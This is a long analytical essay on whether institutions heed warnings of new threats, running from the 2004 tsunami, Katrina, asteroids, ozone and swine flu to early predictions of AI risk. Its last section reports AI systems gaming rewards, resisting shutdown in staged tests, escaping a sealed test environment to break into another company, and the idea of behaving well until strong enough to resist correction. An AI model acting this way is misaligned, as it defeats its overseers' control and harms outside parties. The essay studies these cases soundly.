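Recognition itself failed in this case, unlike in the others. One official saw the danger, but the wider government treated it as a scare, and on the day, the department detected the earthquake without identifying the threat. This makes it the closest of the four cases to level 1 naivety. The threat was also new in the American case, but that warning matched what Stimson and his senior advisers already believed. The people Smith warned had no independent reason to believe the warning and a financial reason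 not to.

Soon after the disaster, the government brought Smith back from retirement to help set up a national warning centre. Within a few years, Thailand had sirens on the coast and a detection buoy at sea.

### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

New Orleans was the best rehearsed of the four. In July 2004 FEMA paid for an exercise in which more than 250 federal, state and local officials spent about a week in Baton Rouge working through an imaginary hurricane called Pam. Weather and flood specialists specified a slow storm with winds of 120 miles an hour, up to 20 inches of rain, and a surge that poured over the levees and left much of the city under at least ten feet of water. In the scenario, the hurricane destroyed over 500,000 buildings and killed more than 60,000 people.

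Katrina struck on 29 August 2005, thirteen months later. The flood was much as the planners had imagined, although they had expected water to run over the levees, and several floodwalls instead collapsed before the water reached the top. The death toll was under 2,000, about a thirtieth of what the exercise had projected, partly because most residents left before the storm, whereas planners had assumed only about a third would.

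The officials in Baton Rouge met to write a plan, not to test a finished one. They worked in groups that each took a subject such as search and rescue, shelters or medical care, and they left several parts for later meetings. The House of Representatives committee that investigated Katrina concluded in *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) that officials at every level had recognised the danger before the storm but had only partly applied the lessons of the Pam exercise. FEMA postponed some of the follow-up sessions, and the Senate's inquiry found that the agency had failed to provide about $15,000 in travel costs for one of them. Planners were still holding workshops in the summer of 2005.

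Transport was the most damaging gap in the plan. Perhaps 100,000 people in New Orleans had no car. The planners in Baton Rouge concentrated on moving people after the storm, left the evacuation beforehand largely to state and local government, and did not decide where the buses would come from. In the spring of 2005 Louisiana made its transport department responsible for arranging evacuation transport, but its head later told Senate investigators that the department had done nothing. FEMA did not order buses for the stranded until the early hours of 31 August, two days after landfall.

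The parts that planners had worked out in detail did better. In Pam, the rescue group planned for boats and helicopters to take people from rooftops to the nearest dry ground, where other vehicles would pick them up and drive them to shelters. Rescuers used this method in Katrina, but many people waited on the dry ground for days because the second stage depended on the missing buses. State health officials opened large emergency medical sites at universities, as they had planned in the exercise. Louisiana redesigned its scheme for opening both sides of the motorways to outbound traffic, but only after the real evacuation for Hurricane Ivan in September 2004 had caused enormous traffic jams.

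Preparation based on an imagined storm and on a real one both improved the response. The imagined storm helped wherever officials turned it into a specific procedure with someone responsible for it, but it had almost no effect where they had only identified a need, such as transport for 100,000 people without cars.

Everyone involved was already familiar with hurricanes. Hurricane Betsy had flooded parts of New Orleans in 1965, and the local newspaper, the *Times-Picayune*, had published a long series in 2002 on what a direct hit would do. Inexperience with hurricanes therefore cannot be the main reason the institutions failed to mobilise adequately. Katrina is poor evidence that novelty keeps institutions from recognising threats. It is better evidence that a government can understand a threat, rehearse for it in detail and still leave the evacuation buses for others to arrange.

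## Threats prepared for in advance, false alarms, and how to count them

The ignored warnings in Japan, the United States and Thailand are well known because they all ended badly. Historians have much less to write about when people act on a warning in time, but three such cases are well documented: astronomers' warnings about asteroids, chemists' warnings about the ozone layer, and biologists' warnings about their own DNA experiments.

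### Asteroids

In 1992 a NASA working group proposed a network of telescopes to find large asteroids before one hit the Earth, but governments did little about it. In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left dark marks that amateurs could see through small telescopes. While the fragments were still landing, a committee of the US House of Representatives asked NASA to plan a ten-year search. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years, and it reached 90% around 2011. In 2005 Congress asked NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but it had found fewer than half of them when the deadline passed.

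Astronomers had foreseen the danger and drawn up a plan, but politicians made it a priority only after an impact they could watch, roughly as Birkland's theory of focusing events predicts. Nobody had ever seen an asteroid destroy a city, but the preparations drew on some experience of impacts on Earth. In 1908 an object exploded over Tunguska in Siberia and flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of forest.

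The warning system had its first real test with 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city, that a telescope in Chile discovered on 27 December 2024. On 29 January 2025 the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a UN-backed group, issued a formal notice, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), which put the chance of a collision at 1.3%, above the 1% threshold for such notices. According to the Global Challenges Foundation, no asteroid had met the UN's reporting criteria since the General Assembly adopted the relevant resolution in 2015. A planning group of 20 space agencies began to discuss possible responses. Kelly Fast, NASA's acting planetary defence officer, says in Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses* that "everything happened the way it should".

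The odds rose to 3.1%, the highest ever for an asteroid according to Live Science's *'City killer' asteroid will narrowly miss the moon, James Webb Telescope reveals*, and then collapsed. This pattern is normal. Early observations leave a long line of places where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact. As a simplification, suppose that every point on the line is equally likely and that the line runs through the Earth. The chance of a collision is then the Earth's diameter divided by the length of the line. The Earth's diameter is 12,742 kilometres, so a chance of 1.3% means a line about 980,000 kilometres long, and 3.1% means one of about 410,000 kilometres. Better observations shorten the line, so the odds rise while the Earth is still on it and drop to almost nothing once it is not. On 24 February 2025, 26 days after the first notice, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025)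 gave the chance as 0.004%.

A false alarm is a warning of a harm that would not have occurred even without countermeasures. The alert was false by that definition, because the asteroid was going to miss anyway. But the network had estimated only a 1.3% chance of a collision. If its calculations are sound, about 99 of every 100 asteroids that just reach the threshold will miss. A low threshold still makes sense because the first response, pointing more telescopes at the object, takes little effort.

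Astronomers had faced a similar scare in 2004, when the chance that a much larger asteroid, Apophis, would hit the Earth reached almost 3%. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) describes the community that responded to the new threat two decades later as "much more structured and prepared". NASA (2025) likewise credits decades of work on telescopes and the institutions that coordinate them. NASA has an interest in that conclusion, but the sequence of public notices supports it.

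The alert ended before anyone had to make an expensive decision. *2024 YR4* (2026) notes that the asteroid would soon be out of practical observing range until 2028, too late to prepare a mission to deflect it. Had the odds stayed at 3%, governments might have had to pay for a mission without knowing whether they needed one. Astronomers searched old images for the asteroid to try to avoid this problem, and in February 2026 the James Webb Space Telescope photographed it. Those images, among the faintest ever taken of an asteroid, ruled out a collision with the Moon, which until then had a 4.3% chance.

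NASA had already rehearsed a deflection in September 2022, when its DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened the orbit from 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 23 minutes. NASA had defined success as a change of 73 seconds. But NASA had chosen the target and the date years ahead. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) quotes a 2022 American planning survey that gave the highest priority to a different demonstration, a rapid-response flight past an asteroid 50 to 100 metres wide. Asteroid 2024 YR4 would have required that kind of mission first.

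### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. Chlorine then destroys ozone, which shields the ground from that light, in two steps:

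Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, although nobody had observed any ozone loss from CFCs or fallen ill from it. A few other countries took similar steps.

Stronger measures took longer. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research but did not require them to cut CFC production. Two months later the British scientists Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs, and they later tightened it to a complete phase-out.

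Scientists had therefore observed the ozone hole before governments made the costly commitments, but it is hard to say how much it influenced them. Scientists did not establish that CFCs had caused the hole until just after the signing, and the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, later maintained that the agreement had not been based on it. The public had certainly heard of it, though. The cheaper measures that governments took before 1985 are clearer evidence of foresight.

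Molina and Rowland's foresight was also imperfect. Their theory implied a gradual loss of ozone around the world, but did not predict the sudden loss over Antarctica every spring, which depends on reactions on the surface of ice clouds. Software that processed NASA's satellite data had flagged the lowest readings as probable errors, and the British group, using an instrument on the ground, published first. The remedy was still right because chemists had correctly identified the cause.

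Whether the response to ozone depletion counts as a success depends on the standard. The European Environment Agency's *EEA draws key lessons from history on using precaution in policy-making* (2002) lists the damage to the ozone layer among the cases in its volume on early warnings. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe all of these cases as false negatives, meaning that warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. The response was slow if measured from 1974, and a hole had opened before governments agreed on cuts, but compared with having no treaty, it was one of the most effective preventive measures ever.

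### The Asilomar meeting

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared that such bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain kinds of experiment until they understood the risks. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

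About 150 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research, with stricter safeguards for experiments judged riskier. The riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into guidelines.

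Of the three cases, this is the strongest evidence for foresight, because the new technique had caused no accidents or near misses. But parts of it were familiar, and biologists were generalising from known dangers. They knew that laboratory workers caught infections from their samples, and SV40 itself had contaminated polio vaccines given to millions of people before 1963.

Asilomar may also have been a false alarm. In the late 1970s government scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that it was far less infectious than the virus. The National Institutes of Health soon relaxed its guidelines. Some participants, including James Watson, came to regret Asilomar. But the biologists lost only months of work on some experiments, and nobody could have known the result in 1975.

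### What the three cases share

| | Asteroids | Ozone | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could experts calculate the risk? | Yes, from the orbit | Partly; they knew the chemistry but disputed the amount of loss | No |
| Who had to act? | A few space agencies | A small number of chemical companies and their governments | A few hundred biologists and the bodies that funded them |
| What did it cost? | About $325 million for DART | Little for spray cans, more for refrigeration | Some delayed experiments |
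| Was there a visible sign? | The comet's impacts on Jupiter | The ozone hole, before the main cuts | No |

Only two conditions appear in every column: few actors were needed, and they had to give up little. These were not enough in Thailand, where a few officials could have installed beach alarms cheaply but did not. The difference may be in who stood to lose by acting. Thai hotel owners feared losing customers over a danger they did not believe in, whereas the biologists who gave up experiments in 1974 had themselves warned of the danger. With so few cases, these conditions are only a plausible list. Researchers cannot calculate the chance of losing control of AI as they would an orbit, and more companies would have to act than in 1974.

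### Swine flu in 1976

Early preparation sometimes turns out to be unnecessary. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918–1919 pandemic. In March President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, and said he would "rather be ahead of the curve than behind it". About 40 million of 200 million Americans received the vaccine, but the pandemic never came.

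Hansen and Tickner trace the alarm to theories based on earlier flu outbreaks. According to one, major epidemics came every eleven years, and according to another, dangerous strains returned after sixty or seventy. As far as scientists knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. Officials also remembered that in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the vaccine before the main outbreaks. This false alarm came from experience, and it resembles over-response in prey.

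One member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed this, although a few members considered it during a break and judged that distribution would take too long. Meanwhile, two studies suggested that the virus was mild. In one, British researchers gave it to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all of them minor. The other study, in monkeys, had a similar result.

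The vaccine may have harmed some people. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, including six deaths. The rate was about one in 100,000 to 200,000 among vaccinated people and less than one in a million among others. The government then suspended the programme. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. Direct federal spending, state and local spending, and the lawsuits probably cost about $224 million in total.

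Whether Ford's decision was wrong when he made it depends partly on how likely a pandemic had to be for vaccination to pay for itself. The flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented an entire loss of that size, a programme costing $224 million paid for itself at any probability of a pandemic above 224/3,900, or about 6%. If it would have prevented half, the threshold is about 11%. Adjusting for inflation would lower both figures, and neither includes a separate value for lives. Hansen and Tickner think it is not at all obvious, even with hindsight, that the decision was an overreaction. The better criticism is that the option of storing the vaccine was neglected, since storage would have kept some of the protection while avoiding the side effects if no pandemic came.

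### The year 2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Estimates of the worldwide repair cost ranged from about $300 billion to $600 billion. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, though ground equipment for American spy satellites failed for several days. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, also miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

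Schubert counts this case among the disasters that people averted through hard work. Critics such as the economist John Quiggin point out that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few serious failures. This comparison is useful because it shows what happened to some of those who ignored the warning. It is imperfect because they often depended less on computers, and many ran software that its makers had already repaired.

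The bug was real, and programmers found it in a great many systems. Critics dispute whether repairing nearly everything beforehand cost less than repairing only what broke would have. If they are right, the warning was true but the response was too large, an error that doesn't show up when warnings are sorted into true and false.

### Counting false alarms in regulation

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) is the best-known attempt to count false alarms. To test critics' claim that precaution leads governments to regulate harmless things, the researchers searched the literature and interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. They accepted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at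 least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. The list in Hansen and Tickner's chapter sorts the 88 cases as follows.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm on which regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
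| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu |

The other three false positives were a label warning that saccharin might cause cancer, long delays in approving food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease was as bad as it had been the year before. Like the swine flu decision, the corn decision was an overreaction to past harm.

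Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that Hansen and colleagues called many highly uncertain risks real, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could hide false positives. The list partly supports this complaint because it puts the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate, which American food regulators consider generally safe, in the same category as Agent Orange. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently but remain confident that there are few genuine false positives.

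The 32 unsettled cases make that confidence hard to share. If all of them proved harmless, and regulators had acted in each, the number of false positives would rise from 4 to 36 of the 88. Proving that something is safe is also much harder than suspecting it of harm. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. Counting only cases with proof of safety will therefore turn up few false positives, however many there are.

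The researchers' definition also excludes alarms that regulators ignored. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it did harm without any regulation by lowering vaccination rates in the United Kingdom. Any count of false alarms should include it, unless the count is only of regulators' mistakes.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", but their method cannot support the comparison because neither set of cases is a sample of all the warnings governments receive. They drew the alleged false positives from critics' complaints, while the European Environment Agency chose the false negatives for its volume because they were failures. Their review does show that a complaint of over-regulation is weak evidence that a danger was imaginary, since at least a substantial minority of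 the complaints concerned real risks.

### Why hindsight distorts the record

People who know the outcome of an event tend to think it was more likely than it seemed at the time. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff gave Israeli students a 150-word account of an obscure event, such as a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them to rate the probability of four possible outcomes. Some accounts gave no outcome. Others ended with a sentence saying that one of the four had happened, whether or not it had. In all 24 comparisons, students who read an outcome rated it as more likely than those who had not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. For example, one group that read no outcome gave Britain a 34% chance of victory, while those who read that Britain had won gave it 57%.

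Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. Their ratings still rose by 9.2 points on average, so they had hardly managed to ignore it. Students who had to guess how uninformed students would answer made much the same mistake. In a separate study, people predicted the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Months later, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to the events they believed had occurred.

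The effect may be less dependable than those results suggest. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two that failed. None of these experiments tested investigators or officials dealing with a real disaster.

Fischhoff writes in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor strongly influenced his experiments. Hindsight bias probably also affects how people judge other ignored warnings and false alarms, because they know the outcome and the people who made the decisions did not. Smith Dharmasaroja's warning looks far more convincing after the 2004 tsunami than it can have looked to a hotel owner in 1998, and the swine flu programme looks foolish after a quiet winter.

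Successful prevention is also hard to see. A presentation by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a UN estimate that the controls on CFCs prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. No doctor can identify the people who were spared. The numbers come from a model of a world without the CFC treaty, so anyone who distrusts the model sees the cost of replacing refrigerators but not the benefit.

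Schubert uses "sleepwalk bias" to describe people's tendency to underestimate future efforts to avert a disaster. He thinks this happens partly because extending a trend is easier than working out how others will respond to it. People also confuse predictions of what will happen with warnings of what will happen unless somebody acts, so a warning that leads people to avert a disaster looks like a failed prediction.

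Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional predictions instead. A forecaster might give a 30% chance of a harm if nobody acts and a 5% chance if the government adopts a particular safeguard. If the government adopts it and the harm doesn't occur, that outcome is evidence about the 5% estimate, but it neither confirms nor refutes the 30% one.

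### An invented count

Suppose institutions receive 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are true. They act on 60% of the true warnings and 10% of the false ones.

| | Acted on | Ignored | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True warnings | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| False warnings | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Assume also that every response works and that every ignored true warning ends in disaster. Institutions then acted on 30 of the 50 true warnings, preventing 30 disasters, and ignored the other 20. A historian who studies only the 20 disasters that happened may conclude that institutions never listen, because each followed an ignored warning. A critic of alarmism who counts the 125 responses after which nothing happened may conclude that all were wasted, although only 95 of them (76%) were.

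Both people have accurate records and still cannot work out the 60%. They can see 20 disasters and 125 responses with quiet outcomes, but not how many of those responses prevented something. Call that number x. The share of true warnings that institutions acted on is

x / (x + 20)

The same history is consistent with x being 0, in which case institutions acted on none of the true warnings, and with x being 125, in which case they acted on 86% of them.

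Evidence about individual responses can narrow the range. Suppose researchers show that 15 of the 125 responses prevented a disaster and 60 did not, but cannot tell for the remaining 50. Then x lies between 15 and 65, and the share lies between 43% and 76%. Orbital calculations settled whether the response prevented a disaster for 2024 YR4. Atmospheric chemistry nearly settles it for ozone, and comparisons with those who did not prepare help with the year 2000 bug.

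Real cases are less clear-cut because responses can fail, as the partly finished plans for New Orleans did. If 6 of the 30 correct responses had failed, the historian would find 26 disasters and might easily overlook the 6 that people had tried to prevent. Responses can also be partial. Nitrites in cured meat can form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism. Instead of banning them, American regulators cut the permitted amount and required an additive that blocks the harmful reaction.

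A more attentive institution would also respond needlessly more often. If acting on 80% of the true warnings required also acting on 20% of the false ones, it would avert 10 more disasters and respond needlessly 95 more times. That is worthwhile if a disaster is more than 9.5 times as bad as a needless response. Loss of control over AI could be bad enough to meet that condition easily, unless the responses are very burdensome or repeated false alarms lead people to ignore the next one.

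The count also leaves out disasters that nobody warned of. If 30 of those occurred as well, institutions would have averted 30 of 80 disasters, or 38%, despite acting on 60% of the true warnings. The lower figure measures how far foresight protects people, but it is harder to find because records of warnings don't include disasters that nobody predicted.

Asilomar and the early bans on spray cans show that institutions sometimes prepare for threats that have not yet hurt them. These cases don't show how often that happens, and the rate could be quite different for the most serious threats. Human history has the same kind of gap as the studies of prey, since it cannot include a catastrophe that left no one to record it.

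## What writers on AI risk foresaw

The first well-known warning that machines might displace people as the dominant species appeared in 1863. Writers kept returning to the idea for the next century and a half, while there was still little or nothing to observe. Their work is a good test of whether people can represent threats they have never experienced, because its publication dates are known and some of its predictions are quite specific.

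### Machines that outthink people

Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter to a Christchurch newspaper. It applied Darwin's theory of evolution, then four years old, to engines and clocks. Butler argued that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves. Humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and the machines would treat people kindly because they needed people to feed and repair them. Butler gave no date, but he had no doubt about the outcome. He called for people to destroy every machine and wrote that if this was already impossible, humanity's servitude had begun.

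In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC radio talk from May 1951, the mathematician and computing pioneer Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century programmers could probably make a machine's typed answers extremely hard to tell from a person's, through a process resembling teaching. He said a thinking machine might think better than people, who would feel humbled even if they controlled it by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He thought the danger of being outthought, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within a thousand years. In another talk that year, quoted in Information Age's *Alan Turing’s nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence*, he said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

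The statistician I. J. Good had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) described a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

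Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought Good had not followed his idea to its most disturbing consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) he wrote that such a machine would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Animals, he noted, often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can simulate possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals. If Vinge is right, AI systems could eventually have the advantage over institutions that foresight is supposed to give people over prey.

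### Machines that pursue the wrong goal

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, worried about machines' speed and badly chosen instructions as much as their intelligence. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that people might not understand what a machine was doing until long after it had finished. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output, for example, could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that anyone using a machine too fast to correct should be sure that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire".

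Wiener also saw a case in which nobody could learn from experience. He expected learning machines to control the launch of weapons in a future war, but engineers would have to train them on war games, because fighting enough real wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country. Officials who rehearse for an unprecedented threat have much the same problem.

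The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the most detailed predictions. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". For example, he argued that without careful design, a chess robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines, copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

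A robot could resist being switched off without any malice. Suppose its only goal is to win chess games, it expects to win 1,000 more if it stays on, and there is a 1% chance that its owner will switch it off before it plays any of them. Preventing this would gain it 10 expected wins. Resources such as computing power would also help it win, and they are useful for almost any other goal. To stop the robot from resisting, designers would have to give it some other goal that outweighed those 10 wins.

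In the talk that accompanied the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro added that such a system would treat any barrier around it as a problem to solve. He also said that a robot told to maximise the number in an internal register that counts its wins could cheat by increasing the number without playing. He thought designers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of what they wanted to happen in the world.

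In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom expected superintelligence to bring explosive progress in every field of science and technology. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak, because people would correct it if it misbehaved, and stops once it is strong enough to resist correction. Good behaviour in a test would then be weak evidence of how the system would behave later.

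### Whether anything would raise the alarm

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* bases a prediction about people's behavior on a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did not report the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but only 10% of the time when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back mostly because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

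Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicted that no event would signal that it was time to act on artificial general intelligence. According to a passage in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), people who waited for such a signal would act too late to help much in the best case, and in the average case would not act until it was essentially over. One of his reasons was that important technologies often seem decades away, even to insiders, five years before they arrive.

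One reader objected that people react to fire alarms partly because schools have drilled them since childhood. If so, training might make up for an unclear signal. Another pointed out that people invented fire alarms for a frequent and observable danger, unlike the danger from AI.

DT Next's *Loss of control* provides a small test of the prediction. In May 2026 a journalist met Nate Soares, who argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and decided not to write about him because the subject seemed premature at best and scaremongering at worst. After a series of incidents that summer, the journalist wrote the article. This supports Yudkowsky's account of why people hold back, but counts against his claim that nothing would make them stop. By September, Huo (2026) was reporting for NPR, in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, that the incidents and a resignation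 at Anthropic had captured public attention. That attention still falls short of an alarm, which would also tell people what to do.

### The predictions and the record

The table compares what these writers expected with what had happened by early October 2026.

| Prediction | Who made it | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines will satisfy the stated measure and defeat the intention | Wiener, Omohundro | Common in trained systems since at least 2016 | Hit |
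| Systems will seek access beyond their task and work around barriers | Omohundro | OpenAI's agents did so in 2026 | Hit |
| Systems will resist being turned off | Omohundro | Some models have done so in staged tests | Undecided |
| Builders will be able to keep powerful systems isolated | Eric Drexler, an engineer whom Vinge disputed | Companies connected their models to the internet | Miss |
| A machine's typed answers will pass for a person's by 2000 | Turing | This happened about 25 years late | Right event, wrong date |
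| Someone will probably build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 | Good | Nobody did | Miss |
| Greater-than-human intelligence will arrive between 2005 and 2030 | Vinge | Experts disagree on how close it is | Undecided |
| Machines will rule over people | Butler, Turing | They do not | Undecided |
| No event will work as a fire alarm | Yudkowsky | Attention has risen, but there is no agreed response | Undecided |

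An early example of the first correct prediction is a boat-racing game that OpenAI researchers described in 2016. They rewarded an AI system for points, expecting it to finish the race. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players while repeatedly catching fire and never finishing. Wiener's bottle factory fails in the same way.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents left a sealed test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that they treated everything standing between them and a higher score as a problem to solve. Omohundro had used nearly the same phrase 18 years earlier. In 2018, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* still dismissed his idea as a fantasy.

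Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to calling these agents "rogue". She argues that the word hides a faulty reward function on a task people assigned, using access people provided. Her point about responsibility is fair, but it hardly weakens the prediction, since Omohundro's chess robot also pursues an assigned goal and his remedy was also better design. It is still unclear whether designers can write goals without such faults.

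The evidence on resisting shutdown is thinner. In 2025 Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down, and in 7 of 100 runs the model sabotaged the shutdown script anyway. Nobody knows whether it did this to protect itself or because the shutdown would have interrupted its task. Omohundro's argument holds in either case, but a 7% rate in an artificial test is far from showing that every advanced system tends to resist shutdown.

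The clearest failure to foresee how people would behave concerned the isolation of AI systems. Drexler thought developers could confine a superhuman machine and examine its results safely. Vinge replied that a machine thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out. He also expected competition to favour systems with fewer restrictions, which was closer to what happened. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and announced plugins that gave it access to the web less than four months later. Turing's nephew, Sir John Dermot Turing, argues in Information Age that a machine able to spread through networks "has escaped in the instant that it is invented".

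### Nobody expected language models

None of these writers foresaw that general ability would come from training a program to predict the next word in a text. Good came closest on the hardware, expecting the first ultraintelligent machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry. Turing chose typed conversation as his example and expected programming to become a kind of teaching. In his 2014 book, Bostrom treated full command of human language as a sign that a system had general intelligence or was very close to it, but he did not expect fluent language to come before general intelligence.

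The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared four months before Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms. Hardly anyone saw it as a warning sign. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Singal dates the field's rapid progress from that paper.

The mistake also affected the warnings. Wiener compared machines to the genies and magic brooms in old stories, which grant wishes literally and ruin the person who made them. But language models learn from human writing, and they usually understand what people mean. Barnett argued in 2023 that this made one part of the alignment problem easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected. They replied that they had never doubted a capable system would understand human values, only that it would act on them. Each reading fits some of the older texts. The 2026 incidents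 favour the reply, since the agents can't have needed much understanding to know that breaking into another company was off limits. But the incidents don't show what more capable systems will do.

### Forecasts of pace

Most of the early writers expected machines to reach these abilities sooner than they did. The typed conversations Turing predicted arrived in about 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Judges picked the model as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a character. Wiener's friends were more accurate. They expected machines to play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, and a computer called Belle earned an American master's rating in 1983, 23 years after his article.

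A MetaFilter reader of the fire-alarm essay objected that artificial intelligence had been ten years away for longer than he had been alive. A commenter on the essay explained how such a forecast could be reasonable. Someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should expect to need 20 rolls. If the 1 has not come up after 50 rolls, the expected wait is still 20 more, even when the next roll will be a 1. Likewise, if each year has the same chance p of bringing a breakthrough, the expected wait is always 1/p years. Forecasters could then be right about the odds and still give no warning that a breakthrough was near.

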